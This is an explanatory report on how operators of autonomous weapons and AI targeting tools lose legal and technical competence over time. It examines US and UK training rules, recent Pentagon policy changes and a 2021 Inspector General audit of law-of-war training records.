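# Training decay among operators of military AI and their grasp of the laws of war

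## What operators must know, and how that knowledge can decline

Armed forces train the people who run autonomous weapons and AI targeting tools in the law on the use of force and in how the systems work. Months or years may then pass before an operator needs either subject in earnest. How much of the training the operator retains by then depends on memory and practice as well as on law and engineering.

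An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator is a person who activates, directs or supervises a weapon system or targeting tool. The first definition follows a Pentagon directive of January 2023 and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) found the wording almost unchanged from 2012, except that the drafters had dropped "human" before "operator". Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapon system" means. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (Mondaq, *National Security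 Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, 2026).

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). Such software can have serious consequences without firing anything. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO, 2023) gives the example of a program that labels contacts as friendly or hostile, which may lead someone further down the chain to use force.

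Operators of either kind of system are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, link the worry about over-reliance to machines whose accuracy surpasses human experience, so a more accurate machine may well get less scrutiny. An operator may also make the opposite mistake and ignore all of the machine's advice.

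In a hypothetical case, an operator supervises an air-defence battery that guards an airbase beside a city. Software classifies each radar track, and the battery fires at any track labelled "hostile" unless she overrides it. One evening, the software labels a track descending towards the city "hostile". The track may be a cruise missile, or a civilian cargo plane whose transponder, the radio device that answers identification queries, has failed. She has twelve seconds to decide whether to override. She took her last course eleven months ago, and the manufacturer changed the classification software four months ago.

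### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, is the set of international rules on how parties to a conflict may fight. Three of its principles apply during the operator's twelve seconds. The standard text of each is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but it accepts the three principles. The principles apply to the operator even though she is defending a base, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence".

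Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A cruise missile on its way to the airbase clearly meets both conditions, but a civilian cargo plane on its way to the city's airport does not.

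The Protocol also treats anyone whose status is doubtful as a civilian. It presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is civilian unless the doubt is resolved. The operator, however, does not yet know what the object is. Read literally, the presumption about objects does not resolve that doubt, so she has to rely on the duty to check.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test compares the harm and advantage expected at the time of the decision, and the treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Even if the track really is a missile, wreckage from the interception may fall on an apartment block, and someone must weigh that risk beforehand against the harm the missile would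 do.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that put the other two principles into effect. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The operator uses the override button to stop it. Much less is feasible in twelve seconds than in an hour, but she can still check the track's speed and height or the civil flight schedule. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* also describes the duties of defenders, the most notable being to keep military objects away from civilian ones. Whoever put the airbase next to the city made her decision harder.

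Air defence is more complicated because the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians cover air warfare only where it may affect people or objects on land, and otherwise leave the law of air warfare unchanged. The rules therefore fully protect the residents under the flight path. For the crew of the cargo plane, Article 57(4) requires all reasonable precautions against the loss of civilian lives, in addition to any other rules that govern combat in the air. Operators must also follow the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. These may be stricter than the law and might, for example, forbid the operator to let the battery fire on the basis of a single piece of identifying evidence.

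### What competence consists of

An operator can recite all of this and still decide badly. Her competence has at least three parts, and they can fail separately.

Operators must know the laws of war. Armies teach these laws early and to everyone. In the US Army, all soldiers receive a minimum level of instruction during initial training, and units and army schools add further levels, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Efficacy of the U.S. Army’s Law of War Training Program*.

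She also needs to know what the system can and cannot do, including the conditions it was designed for. Van Diggelen's group describes a naval gun called Goalkeeper, which can fire at incoming missiles autonomously. Crews must know to use that mode only in open waters against fast missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires training to cover the limits of a system's autonomy as well as the law of war. The operator at the airbase most needs to know what evidence the system's "hostile" label is based on.

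The remaining part, the skill of combining the two kinds of knowledge under time pressure, is the hardest to teach and test. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a US colonel's account of a situation in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. The researchers observe that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance on which to choose. A soldier may know both principles perfectly and still have no practised way of using them to decide.

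The same researchers say a decision-maker needs "moral ability", which means enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. Training supplies only the expertise. They also distinguish control exercised in advance, when there is time to think but little detail about the situation, from control exercised in the moment, when the detail is available but there is little time to consider it. At the airbase, a commander made much of the legal judgement in advance by choosing the battery's firing mode and zones. The operator has to judge whatever the commander could not foresee. If the system's design gives her too little time or information even for that, refresher training will not help, and in the researchers' account she becomes a scapegoat for a fault in the system.

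In a small trial by the group, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. They reported feeling less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight, and having difficulty telling friend from foe. The trial recorded their experiences but did not score legal decisions, so it provides little evidence of how accurate an operator's judgement would be, with or without fresh training.

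The fourth requirement is willingness to follow the rules. A soldier may know the law, understand the weapon and have the skill, and still fire out of anger or because the unit expects it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and other organisations train hundreds of thousands of soldiers and fighters a year, but the ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024) describes little systematic quantitative research on whether this training changes attitudes or conduct in battle. It does report, from surveys of soldiers, that training in the law and in norms of restraint can have significant effects on both attitudes and conduct. Such surveys measure what soldiers are prepared to do, not what an operator can work out in twelve seconds.

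### Three ways to lose it

Skill decay is the loss of trained skill or knowledge over a period in which a person does not use it. The retention interval is the time between the last practice and the next test or use. For example, an operator who finished her course eleven months ago and has had a desk job since then has a retention interval of eleven months.

Arnold and Jones (2024), in *How to Make Military Training STICK*, write that what people learn begins to erode soon after training, especially for tasks that are difficult, infrequent or not performed straight away. Overriding an air-defence battery in wartime is all three. Arnold runs a training company and the paper recommends a training method, so the claim deserves some caution. *Prevention of surgical skill decay*, a 2013 article in *Military Medicine*, raises the same concern about military medical staff, who may lose specialised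 skills such as keyhole surgery during idle stretches of the deployment cycle. The comparison is fair for working a console but poor for weighing civilian harm, because keyhole surgery is largely a skill of hand and eye.

In the invented case, skill decay would probably look like slowness. The operator remembers that she should check the label but not which menu brings up the raw track, so she tries two wrong ones and reaches the right screen with three seconds left. Or she remembers a rule about doubt but not whether doubt counts for or against attacking. The remedy is practice that comes before the skill is gone and is similar enough to the real decision to exercise the parts that fade.

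Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task, although the person is still at work. In a variant of the earlier case, the operator has been at the console nearly every day for eleven months and is, on paper, the most experienced person in the unit. The software has classified every track in that time, nearly always correctly, so she has never had to do it herself. When the cargo plane appears, she opens the raw track at once but cannot read it. The speed and rate of descent fit an aircraft on its landing approach much better than a missile, but she has not drawn that conclusion unaided for a year.

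A yearly refresher course would do little for an operator who relies on software to classify tracks, because she would lose the skill again in her daily work. She needs to classify tracks by hand regularly, perhaps using recorded ones with the software's label hidden, or a division of labour that leaves some of the work to people. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to read a track, whereas automation bias leads an operator who still has that ability not to check. The two reinforce each other, since an operator who skips a check also misses a chance to practise.

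A person's knowledge is outdated when they remember it correctly but the system, setting or rule it describes has changed. Suppose that air-defense software used to label a track "hostile" only if it flew like a missile and failed to answer an identification query. Since an update, the software can apply the label based on flight path alone when jamming blocks the query, and it marks these cases with a small symbol. An operator who remembers only the old rule sees "hostile", assumes that the aircraft received a query and did not answer, and lets the battery fire based on flight path alone.

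Operators can also trust updated software too little. If the old version often raised false alarms and the new version does not, an operator who learned to distrust the old one may override a correct label and let a missile through to the base.

More practice of the old material would make either error worse, because it would make her quicker and more confident in a mistake. A notice and short training on the change would help if she received them before she next takes the console. A yearly course cannot do this reliably. In the invented case, the update came seven months after one course and five months before the next. Such gaps may become more common. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since September 2026, that aims to speed up software delivery across the department. The guidance concerns developers, but faster delivery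 would mean more updates that could make operators' knowledge out of date. New rules of engagement have the same effect, even if the software does not change.

### Currency and proficiency

Military organisations commonly track training by date. Currency means having done a required task or course within a set period, while proficiency means being able to do the task to standard now, as shown by a test.

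If the battery's unit requires a course every twelve months, the operator is current for another month. Her record would look the same whether or not she could find the right menu, read a raw track or explain what "hostile" has meant since the update. A colleague who took the course fourteen months ago would no longer be current, even if he had spent the past year testing the new software against recorded tracks and could pass any reasonable examination on it. A commander who went by dates alone would put her at the console instead of him.

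Testing can detect these declines only if the test is well designed. A multiple-choice paper on distinction and proportionality measures knowledge of the rules, which may be the part that matters least when an operator has only seconds to decide. A console drill on last year's software would certify operators whose knowledge is out of date. To catch all three kinds of decline, a test would have to show the operator a doubtful track on the current software, allow twelve seconds for a decision, and score both the decision and the reasons for it.

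A search found no study that measures how legal judgement decays in operators of autonomous weapons, though one may exist, perhaps classified. Estimates therefore have to come from research on surgeons, pilots, missile crews and soldiers in ordinary law-of-war courses. These estimates are more applicable to procedures such as finding the right screen, which resemble others whose decay psychologists have measured. They are weakest for judging whether the expected harm to an apartment block is excessive, because that is not a procedure.

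## What the United States requires of operators, and how often

Treaties require states to teach their armed forces the law of war, and American regulations add duties for the people who operate autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons requires the services to train operators and to certify that they have done so. It does not set how often operators must retrain or requalify, so any such interval has to come from a service, a command or a unit.

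### The treaty duties

Article 83 of Additional Protocol I requires states to spread knowledge of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol as widely as possible, in peace and war, and to include both in military instruction. Authorities responsible for applying them in wartime must be "fully acquainted" with the text. Article 87 requires commanders, according to their level of responsibility, to ensure that the people under their command are aware of their obligations. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders on applying the law and on how to teach it.

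The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so these articles do not bind it as treaty law. But it is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, each of which has a shorter provision requiring states to include its text in programmes of military instruction. American forces would therefore have to teach at least this part of the law of war even if the Pentagon had no policy of its own.

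None of these treaties sets an interval or requires a test. A state that taught every recruit only once could argue that it had met the 1949 wording. That argument would be much weaker under Article 87, because a soldier who has forgotten an obligation is no longer aware of it. Read literally, Article 87 is therefore the treaty rule closest to a standard of proficiency, though it leaves each commander to decide how to check what soldiers remember.

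Legal advisers can make up for some of what operators forget, but only if there is time to ask them. The operator at the airbase has twelve seconds, too little time to call a lawyer. A lawyer could have helped months earlier by reviewing the battery's firing zones with the commander or by adding a case like the cargo plane to the operator's training course.

### Directive 3000.09

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the Department of Defense's rule specifically for autonomous weapons. It replaced a 2012 version and covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

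The last exclusion may apply to some decision-support systems. The directive covers software that finds or ranks targets inside a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition of such a weapon includes those functions. But a stand-alone program that recommends targets to a headquarters is arguably not a weapon system. If it isn't, other policies would govern its users' training, even if their decisions led to just as many strikes.

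Above all, the directive requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. To that end, each system must have its own training, doctrine and tactics, as well as rigorous testing of its hardware and software. These measures are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and seldom fail.

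The directive makes the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies responsible for certifying operators. They must certify that operators "have been trained" in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics so that they can exercise appropriate judgement. The training must also prepare operators to use the weapon with care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

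As worded, though, the certificate shows only that an operator once finished the course, even if that was two years ago and the operator has forgotten most of it. The directive sets no expiry date for the certificate, does not require operators to pass a test, and has no rule for operators who return to the console after a posting elsewhere. The training has to cover the rules of engagement that apply or that the service can reasonably expect to apply, so an unexpected later change could leave a properly certified operator with outdated knowledge.

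The same officials also have a recurring duty to "periodically review" training, tactics and doctrine to ensure that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The directive does not define "periodically", and it requires officials to review the training rather than test the people who took it. A service could therefore revise its syllabus every year without ever retesting operators who learned from an older one. A service that wanted to retest its operators could cite the review's purpose, which is to ensure that they understand the system, but the directive does not require retesting.

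The most demanding check on training comes before a new autonomous weapon enters service. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must verify that a demonstration has shown that the weapon's design, doctrine and training allow operators to exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war. They must also verify that adequate training is available, periodically reviewed, and used by operators and commanders. A demonstration is better evidence than a certificate of attendance, but the operators involved are presumably freshly trained, so it can reveal little about how they would perform a year later. The officials repeat the review only if the weapon or its intended use changes substantially.

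Many weapons do not need this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attack, provided they engage objects and not people. The battery at the airbase fits that description closely, so no senior official in Washington would have to verify that its training works. The Army or Air Force would still have to certify the operator and review her course. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver covers the review and approval requirements but not the separate duty to certify operators, so the service must still train them.

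Outsiders can seldom tell whether such a review has taken place. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the process. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. The public record therefore leaves it unclear whether the senior officials have ever examined an operator course for an autonomous weapon, let alone rejected one.

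Stricter rules may exist below the level of the directive. Under it, the under secretary for personnel and readiness oversees training policy for individuals and units, and combatant commanders must use these weapons only in ways consistent with the operators' training. The Army has long put its air-defence crews through graded drills under its own manuals, so operators of established systems may well face regular tests that are not in the directive. A unit with a new drone or new software may have no established drills to draw on.

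The Department of Defense has more specific rules for retesting weapons than for retraining their operators. After initial operational testing, further changes to a weapon must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that critical safety features still work, and each new operating state may need its own tests. The directive has no similar requirement to retrain operators when the software changes.

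### Law-of-war training for all personnel

The Pentagon's general rules for teaching the law of war also apply to operators. They are set out in Directive 2311.01, the DoD Law of War Program, last reissued in July 2020. The directive requires the department's components to run effective programmes to prevent violations, including training, and to make qualified legal advisers available to commanders. It follows the long-standing American principle that people should know the law as well as their duties require, so a drone operator should know more about distinction than a cook. The services decide how much more operators should know and how often to teach them.

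Earlier editions of AR 350-1, the Army's main training regulation, divided law-of-war instruction into three levels. Recruits received Level A during initial training. Units taught Level B every year, and again before a deployment when ordered to. Army schools taught Level C to officers and others according to their future responsibilities. The yearly Level B course was a currency requirement. The Army reissued AR 350-1 in 2025 as part of an effort to shorten its list of mandatory subjects, so the older schedule may not match what soldiers must attend today.

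The core of the lower levels was a list called The Soldier's Rules. Under these rules, soldiers must, among other things, fight only enemy combatants, spare those who surrender and destroy no more than the mission requires. The rules are good for an infantryman and easy to memorise, but they would help the operator at the airbase very little, because she has to work out whether the track is a combatant's weapon or a civilian aircraft. The yearly sessions might never include a radar display.

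This general system has no separate curriculum for autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 relies on Directive 2311.01 for the legal review of each new weapon. In that review, lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with the law, not whether a given operator can use it lawfully at a given time. An operator may therefore learn the law in one course and how to use the console in another, from different instructors and on different dates, with only the services' certification to show that she can combine them.

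### The British approach

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Articles 82, 83 and 87 bind it directly. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies to AI across the ministry and the armed forces, not only to weapons. JSP 936 therefore covers a British officer who uses a stand-alone program to rank targets, while Directive 3000.09 may not cover an American officer doing the same.

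JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs. Defence organisations must also name a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Like the American directive, the policy sets general standards and assigns responsibility, and it appears to set no fixed interval for retraining operators. In both countries, people at lower levels must decide what "appropriate" means for the content and timing of training.

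British experience also shows that a yearly training requirement does not guarantee that soldiers know the rules they need. Baha Mousa, an Iraqi hotel receptionist, died in British Army custody in Basra in September 2003 after soldiers hooded him, forced him into stress positions and beat him. The public inquiry under Sir William Gage, which reported in 2011, found that soldiers had yearly training in the law of war but that it did not properly teach the existing ban on hooding and stress positions as aids to interrogation, so soldiers had met the requirement without learning the ban. Guarding a prisoner is very different from supervising a missile battery, and the case involved brutality as well as ignorance, but it still shows the risk of requiring a course without checking that it covers what the job demands.

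### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 30 September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reduction in mandatory training that did not directly serve warfighting. The subjects he named included cybersecurity, the handling of controlled unclassified information, the Privacy Act and records management, but not the law of war. The order's general principle was that the department should consolidate, reduce or abolish training without a direct link to fighting, so its effect on law-of-war courses depends on whether officials see that link. They have good reason to see one, because the courses cover whom soldiers may attack.

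In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the text. According to their account, carried by NDTV, it describes current practice as a human starting each action and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use.

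Moving operators from starting actions to monitoring them would change what they have to practise. An operator who starts every engagement rehearses at least part of the decision each time, while one who monitors may go for months without making a decision and then have to notice within seconds that the machine has made a mistake. This part of the doctrine is a forecast, not an order to field such systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

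Two months later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomy policy, Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum is dated 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. A search of announcements and news reports up to 2 December 2026 found no published replacement. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new version appears, the 2023 directive is the best public evidence of what operators must do. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought the update could radically change the American approach, so the training duties may be changed or dropped.

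President Trump also ordered the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to develop and implement an AI curriculum within 120 days, by 3 October. It must teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in accordance with the applicable guidance and to "maintain literacy" on what current AI can and cannot do. "Maintain" suggests a continuing duty, which is more than the services' certificate of past training requires. But the memorandum does not define "relevant personnel" or specify how often they must repeat the training. Officials must review the policy every year, but an operator working under it could have no date for her next test.

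KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office that helps manage education on the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems dealt more directly with operators. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the department will not count the purchase or delivery of a system as a success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends partly on training. By that standard, a base with a new jammer but nobody qualified to run it does not yet have a defence against drones. The principle is sound, and unusual in a document about faster procurement.

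Most of the memo concerns speed. Lawyers should generally finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials should grant interim approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. Each obstacle to approval must have an owner and a deadline. The department's announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists deadlines for operating authority and legal review but none for training operators or refreshing their skills. It also says the memo leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth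 issued a corrected copy in November.

If systems arrive faster, commanders will need trained operators sooner and will be tempted to shorten the course. Whether they do depends on how they apply the principle about training. A commander who takes it literally would have to hold back a system that has every approval but lacks competent operators, yet the same memo instructs commanders to treat delay as an operational risk.

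The Pentagon has also begun to reorganise the workforce. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a team to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists an existing joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment, and notes that the Army plans to expand its career fields for unmanned systems and robotics. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a follow-up memo of 30 November set 4 December as the date for giving all the services direction on robotics career fields. The project's leaders want the command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

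Career fields could do more for competence than another yearly course. A soldier who operates robots as a profession has shorter gaps between uses than one who takes a course and then returns to other work. A specialist branch could also write one standard for everyone, replacing the separate ones each service writes today. Such a branch would not by itself prevent deskilling in full-time operators whose software does all the classifying. The plans are at an early stage. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would create a similar command with dedicated career fields, but the provision may not make it into the final law.

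### Whether training can secure human judgement

Defenders of the American policy see training as one of several safeguards. Engineers test the weapon, lawyers review it, the services train its operators, and commanders answer for its use. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called this "a very responsible approach" in an interview before the 2023 revision, as recounted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The article notes that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The policy does require judgement, which a person may exercise well before the weapon fires.

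American diplomats defended that choice in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. They argued that the appropriate level of judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions within one weapon, so no single standard would suit them all. A person can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling its every movement. In 2023 the United States also launched a legally non-binding political declaration on military AI, which the United Kingdom and dozens of other states have endorsed. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems well enough to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

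Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of judgement is or who decides. It also considers the 2023 wording on testing, training and doctrine weaker. In the 2012 text, which the Department of Defense amended slightly in 2017, these measures "will ensure" that the weapons perform as they should. In the 2023 text they provide "sufficient confidence", a phrase that Human Rights Watch counted six times. The organisation worries that officials could treat a weapon as safe because they have completed the listed steps. This worry is reasonable for operator training in particular, because issuing a certificate is the easiest step to complete.

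The directive's new definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This makes another Human Rights Watch criticism less persuasive. It feared that the definition covers force against the wrong target but leaves out harm to civilians and their infrastructure near the right one. An operator whose training follows the definition would have to consider nearby civilians and infrastructure as well as the target.

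In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observed that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. It called for new binding rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed requiring effective human supervision and limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. Human Rights Watch wants similar rules, which it describes as "meaningful human control", and counted more than 70 countries in favour of a treaty.

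If the Red Cross is right, better training alone could not solve the problem. Suppose an operator launches a weapon to search a wide area for several hours. Even if she knows the law perfectly and understands the software, she cannot weigh harm to a bus that has not yet arrived. Refresher training might teach her to choose a smaller area or a shorter search, but she still could not know at launch what would enter the area later.

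Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses, has raised a different objection. NDTV reports that the company fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A well-trained operator can compensate for some of an unreliable system's errors, but only if she has time to notice them.

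A Pentagon official replied at a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023 that the drafters had removed the word "control" from a passage for technical accuracy, and because people kept asking what it meant and how it differed from judgement. He said the requirement for appropriate human judgement remained. Another official, quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". American diplomats have argued more broadly that the law of war regulates how forces conduct attacks and does not prescribe a particular form of control. They also argue that autonomy may make attacks more precise and so spare civilians whom a frightened or tired soldier would have hit.

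The official argument is strongest for weapons like the airbase battery, which covers a small area, engages only objects in the air and has an operator who can stop it. Under those conditions, a well-trained person can exercise judgement in the moment. The argument weakens as the area grows and the operator's last chance to intervene comes longer before the attack. For such weapons, the limits the Red Cross proposes seem to offer better protection than any training course.

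Even at the airbase, the argument depends on the operator still being as good as she was when her service certified her. Human Rights Watch criticizes the policy's wording, the review process and the lack of control, but does not press this point. If she has lost half her skill at reading a track, the Pentagon is relying on a safeguard that is weaker than its paperwork suggests. Finding out would require testing her on the current software, and Directive 3000.09 leaves it to her service to decide whether and when to test her.

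## How training dates are tracked, and what auditors found

The service of the operator at the airbase will keep a record of when she last took each course, whether or not it ever tests her. Commanders use these records to decide who may deploy or take a shift, and auditors use them to check whether units have followed the rules. Since 2015, official audits have found missed training, incomplete records and gaps in course content. None of the auditors tested how much personnel still knew.

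### From the classroom to the database

Typically, a military lawyer gives an hour's briefing on the law of war, the soldiers sign a roster, and a clerk enters the course and date under each name in a database. For an online course, the software usually makes the entry automatically when a soldier reaches the end or passes a short quiz. The database then adds the permitted interval to the date to show when the soldier must retake the course.

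The US Army has mainly tracked training in the Digital Training Management System, which it has been replacing with the Army Training Information System. The older system holds each soldier's rifle scores, fitness results and mandatory courses, and the record moves with the soldier from unit to unit. A rifle entry includes how many targets the soldier hit, but a law-of-war entry is often only a date.

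Commanders mostly see a summary called the completion rate, which is the number of people whose training is current divided by the number whose training should be. The rate depends partly on whom the unit counts. If 90 of its 100 members are current, the rate is 90 per cent. If the unit leaves out six overdue members because they are in hospital, on leave or newly arrived, the rate rises to 90 out of 94, or nearly 96 per cent, even though no one has done any more training.

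A soldier whose law-of-war training lapses usually just goes on an overdue list and attends the next session. But a lapse before a deployment can delay the soldier's departure.

Aviation rules are stricter, and the US Air Force applies them to drone crews as well as to pilots in cockpits. Its manuals list events that crews must repeat, such as landing or practising a weapons release, and set the longest permitted gap for each. Crew members who exceed the limit lose currency in that event and may perform it only under supervision until they have repeated it to an instructor's satisfaction. After a long lapse, they may have to take a requalification course. An examiner also watches crew members fly at set intervals and grades them, so the Air Force tracks proficiency as well as currency.

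Similar rules for the operator at the airbase would give her one due date for reading a raw track by hand and another for using the override. If she missed either, she would have to leave the console until an instructor had watched her do the overdue task. Legal judgement is harder to fit into such a scheme. An instructor can count landings, but an operator may finish a posting without seeing a real track of doubtful status, so the unit would have to stage one.

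### The arithmetic of an annual rule

Suppose a unit has 120 operators who must take a course every twelve months, and ten of them take it each month. Everyone is current, so the completion rate is 100 per cent. On any given day, the time since an operator's last course ranges from zero to twelve months and averages six. Thirty operators took the course more than nine months ago, and ten of those took it more than eleven months ago. More generally, if training dates are evenly spread over an interval *T*, the average time since training is *T*/2.

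A unit that trains everyone together in January has the same average time since training over the year as one that staggers its courses, but on any given date its operators are all equally fresh or equally out of practice. If an attack comes in late December, every operator took the course more than eleven months ago, although the completion rate is still 100 per cent.

A rule that requires one course per calendar year allows gaps of more than a year. A soldier who trains in January of one year and December of the next has complied in both years, despite a 23-month gap. Uneven spacing also raises the average time since the last course. If an operator trains in April of odd years and October of even years, her gaps alternate between 18 months and six. The average gap is still twelve months, but she spends three-quarters of her time in the long gaps, when her last course was nine months ago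 on average, and one quarter in the short gaps, when it was three. Her overall average is therefore 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.5 months, compared with six months if her courses were evenly spaced.

Required training intervals have differed greatly. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Central Command and U.S. Special Operations Command Implementation* (2021) reports that the Air Force required law-of-war training only every three years, while Special Operations Command required it every year and again before deployment. A less redacted release of the same evaluation adds that a directive in Afghanistan required monthly sessions for the people who approved strikes and the cells that supported them. A unit could be called "100 per cent current" under any of these rules, but if training dates were evenly spread, the average time since training would be 18 months under the Air Force rule,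 six months under the yearly rule and about two weeks under the directive in Afghanistan.

### The 2021 evaluation

Between January and September 2021, evaluators from the Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined how two commands administered the law-of-war programme. The two were Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and Special Operations Command, which prepares special forces for missions worldwide. The evaluators read policies and training briefings, interviewed staff, and asked how each command tracked and verified its training.

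The auditors did not examine whether forces applied the law during operations or judge whether any particular incident was a violation. They also used no computer-processed data, so their report describes who was responsible for the records but does not give completion rates or show whether the databases were accurate.

Central Command trained its own headquarters staff every year and relied mainly on the services to train everyone else before they deployed. Its regulation also required periodic reviews of the training troops received in the region. Officials told the evaluators that they took "periodic" to mean yearly, but they had carried out no formal reviews. They left the reviews to subordinate commands, which left the training to individual units. In Afghanistan, the legal staff of the American headquarters relied on deployed units to run, certify and track their own training. A unit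 could therefore teach a course and certify it without a formal check by anyone above it on what it had taught.

The evaluators found gaps in what the training covered. The legal staff in Afghanistan offered units a standard briefing, but its two most recent versions did not explain how to report a possible violation. Special Operations Command reviewed its components' briefings in 2020, found nothing wrong and kept no record of the results. The evaluators read 15 of the briefings and found shortcomings in how 11 of them covered reporting. Ten did not mention that a soldier could report through a lawyer, the military police or an inspector general as well as through the chain of command. Eight did not make clear that soldiers must also report violations by allies and enemies, and four left out reporting altogether. The DoD Inspector General accepted that the material covered the rest of the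 law thoroughly.

A soldier who sat through one of those four briefings would have the same database entry as one who had learned the full procedure. One case in the evaluation suggests why the difference in training matters. A member of the force reported a possible violation to a supervisor, who did not pass it on. The member then reported it to the Pentagon's hotline in August 2019. Someone who had never heard of other reporting channels might not have taken it any further.

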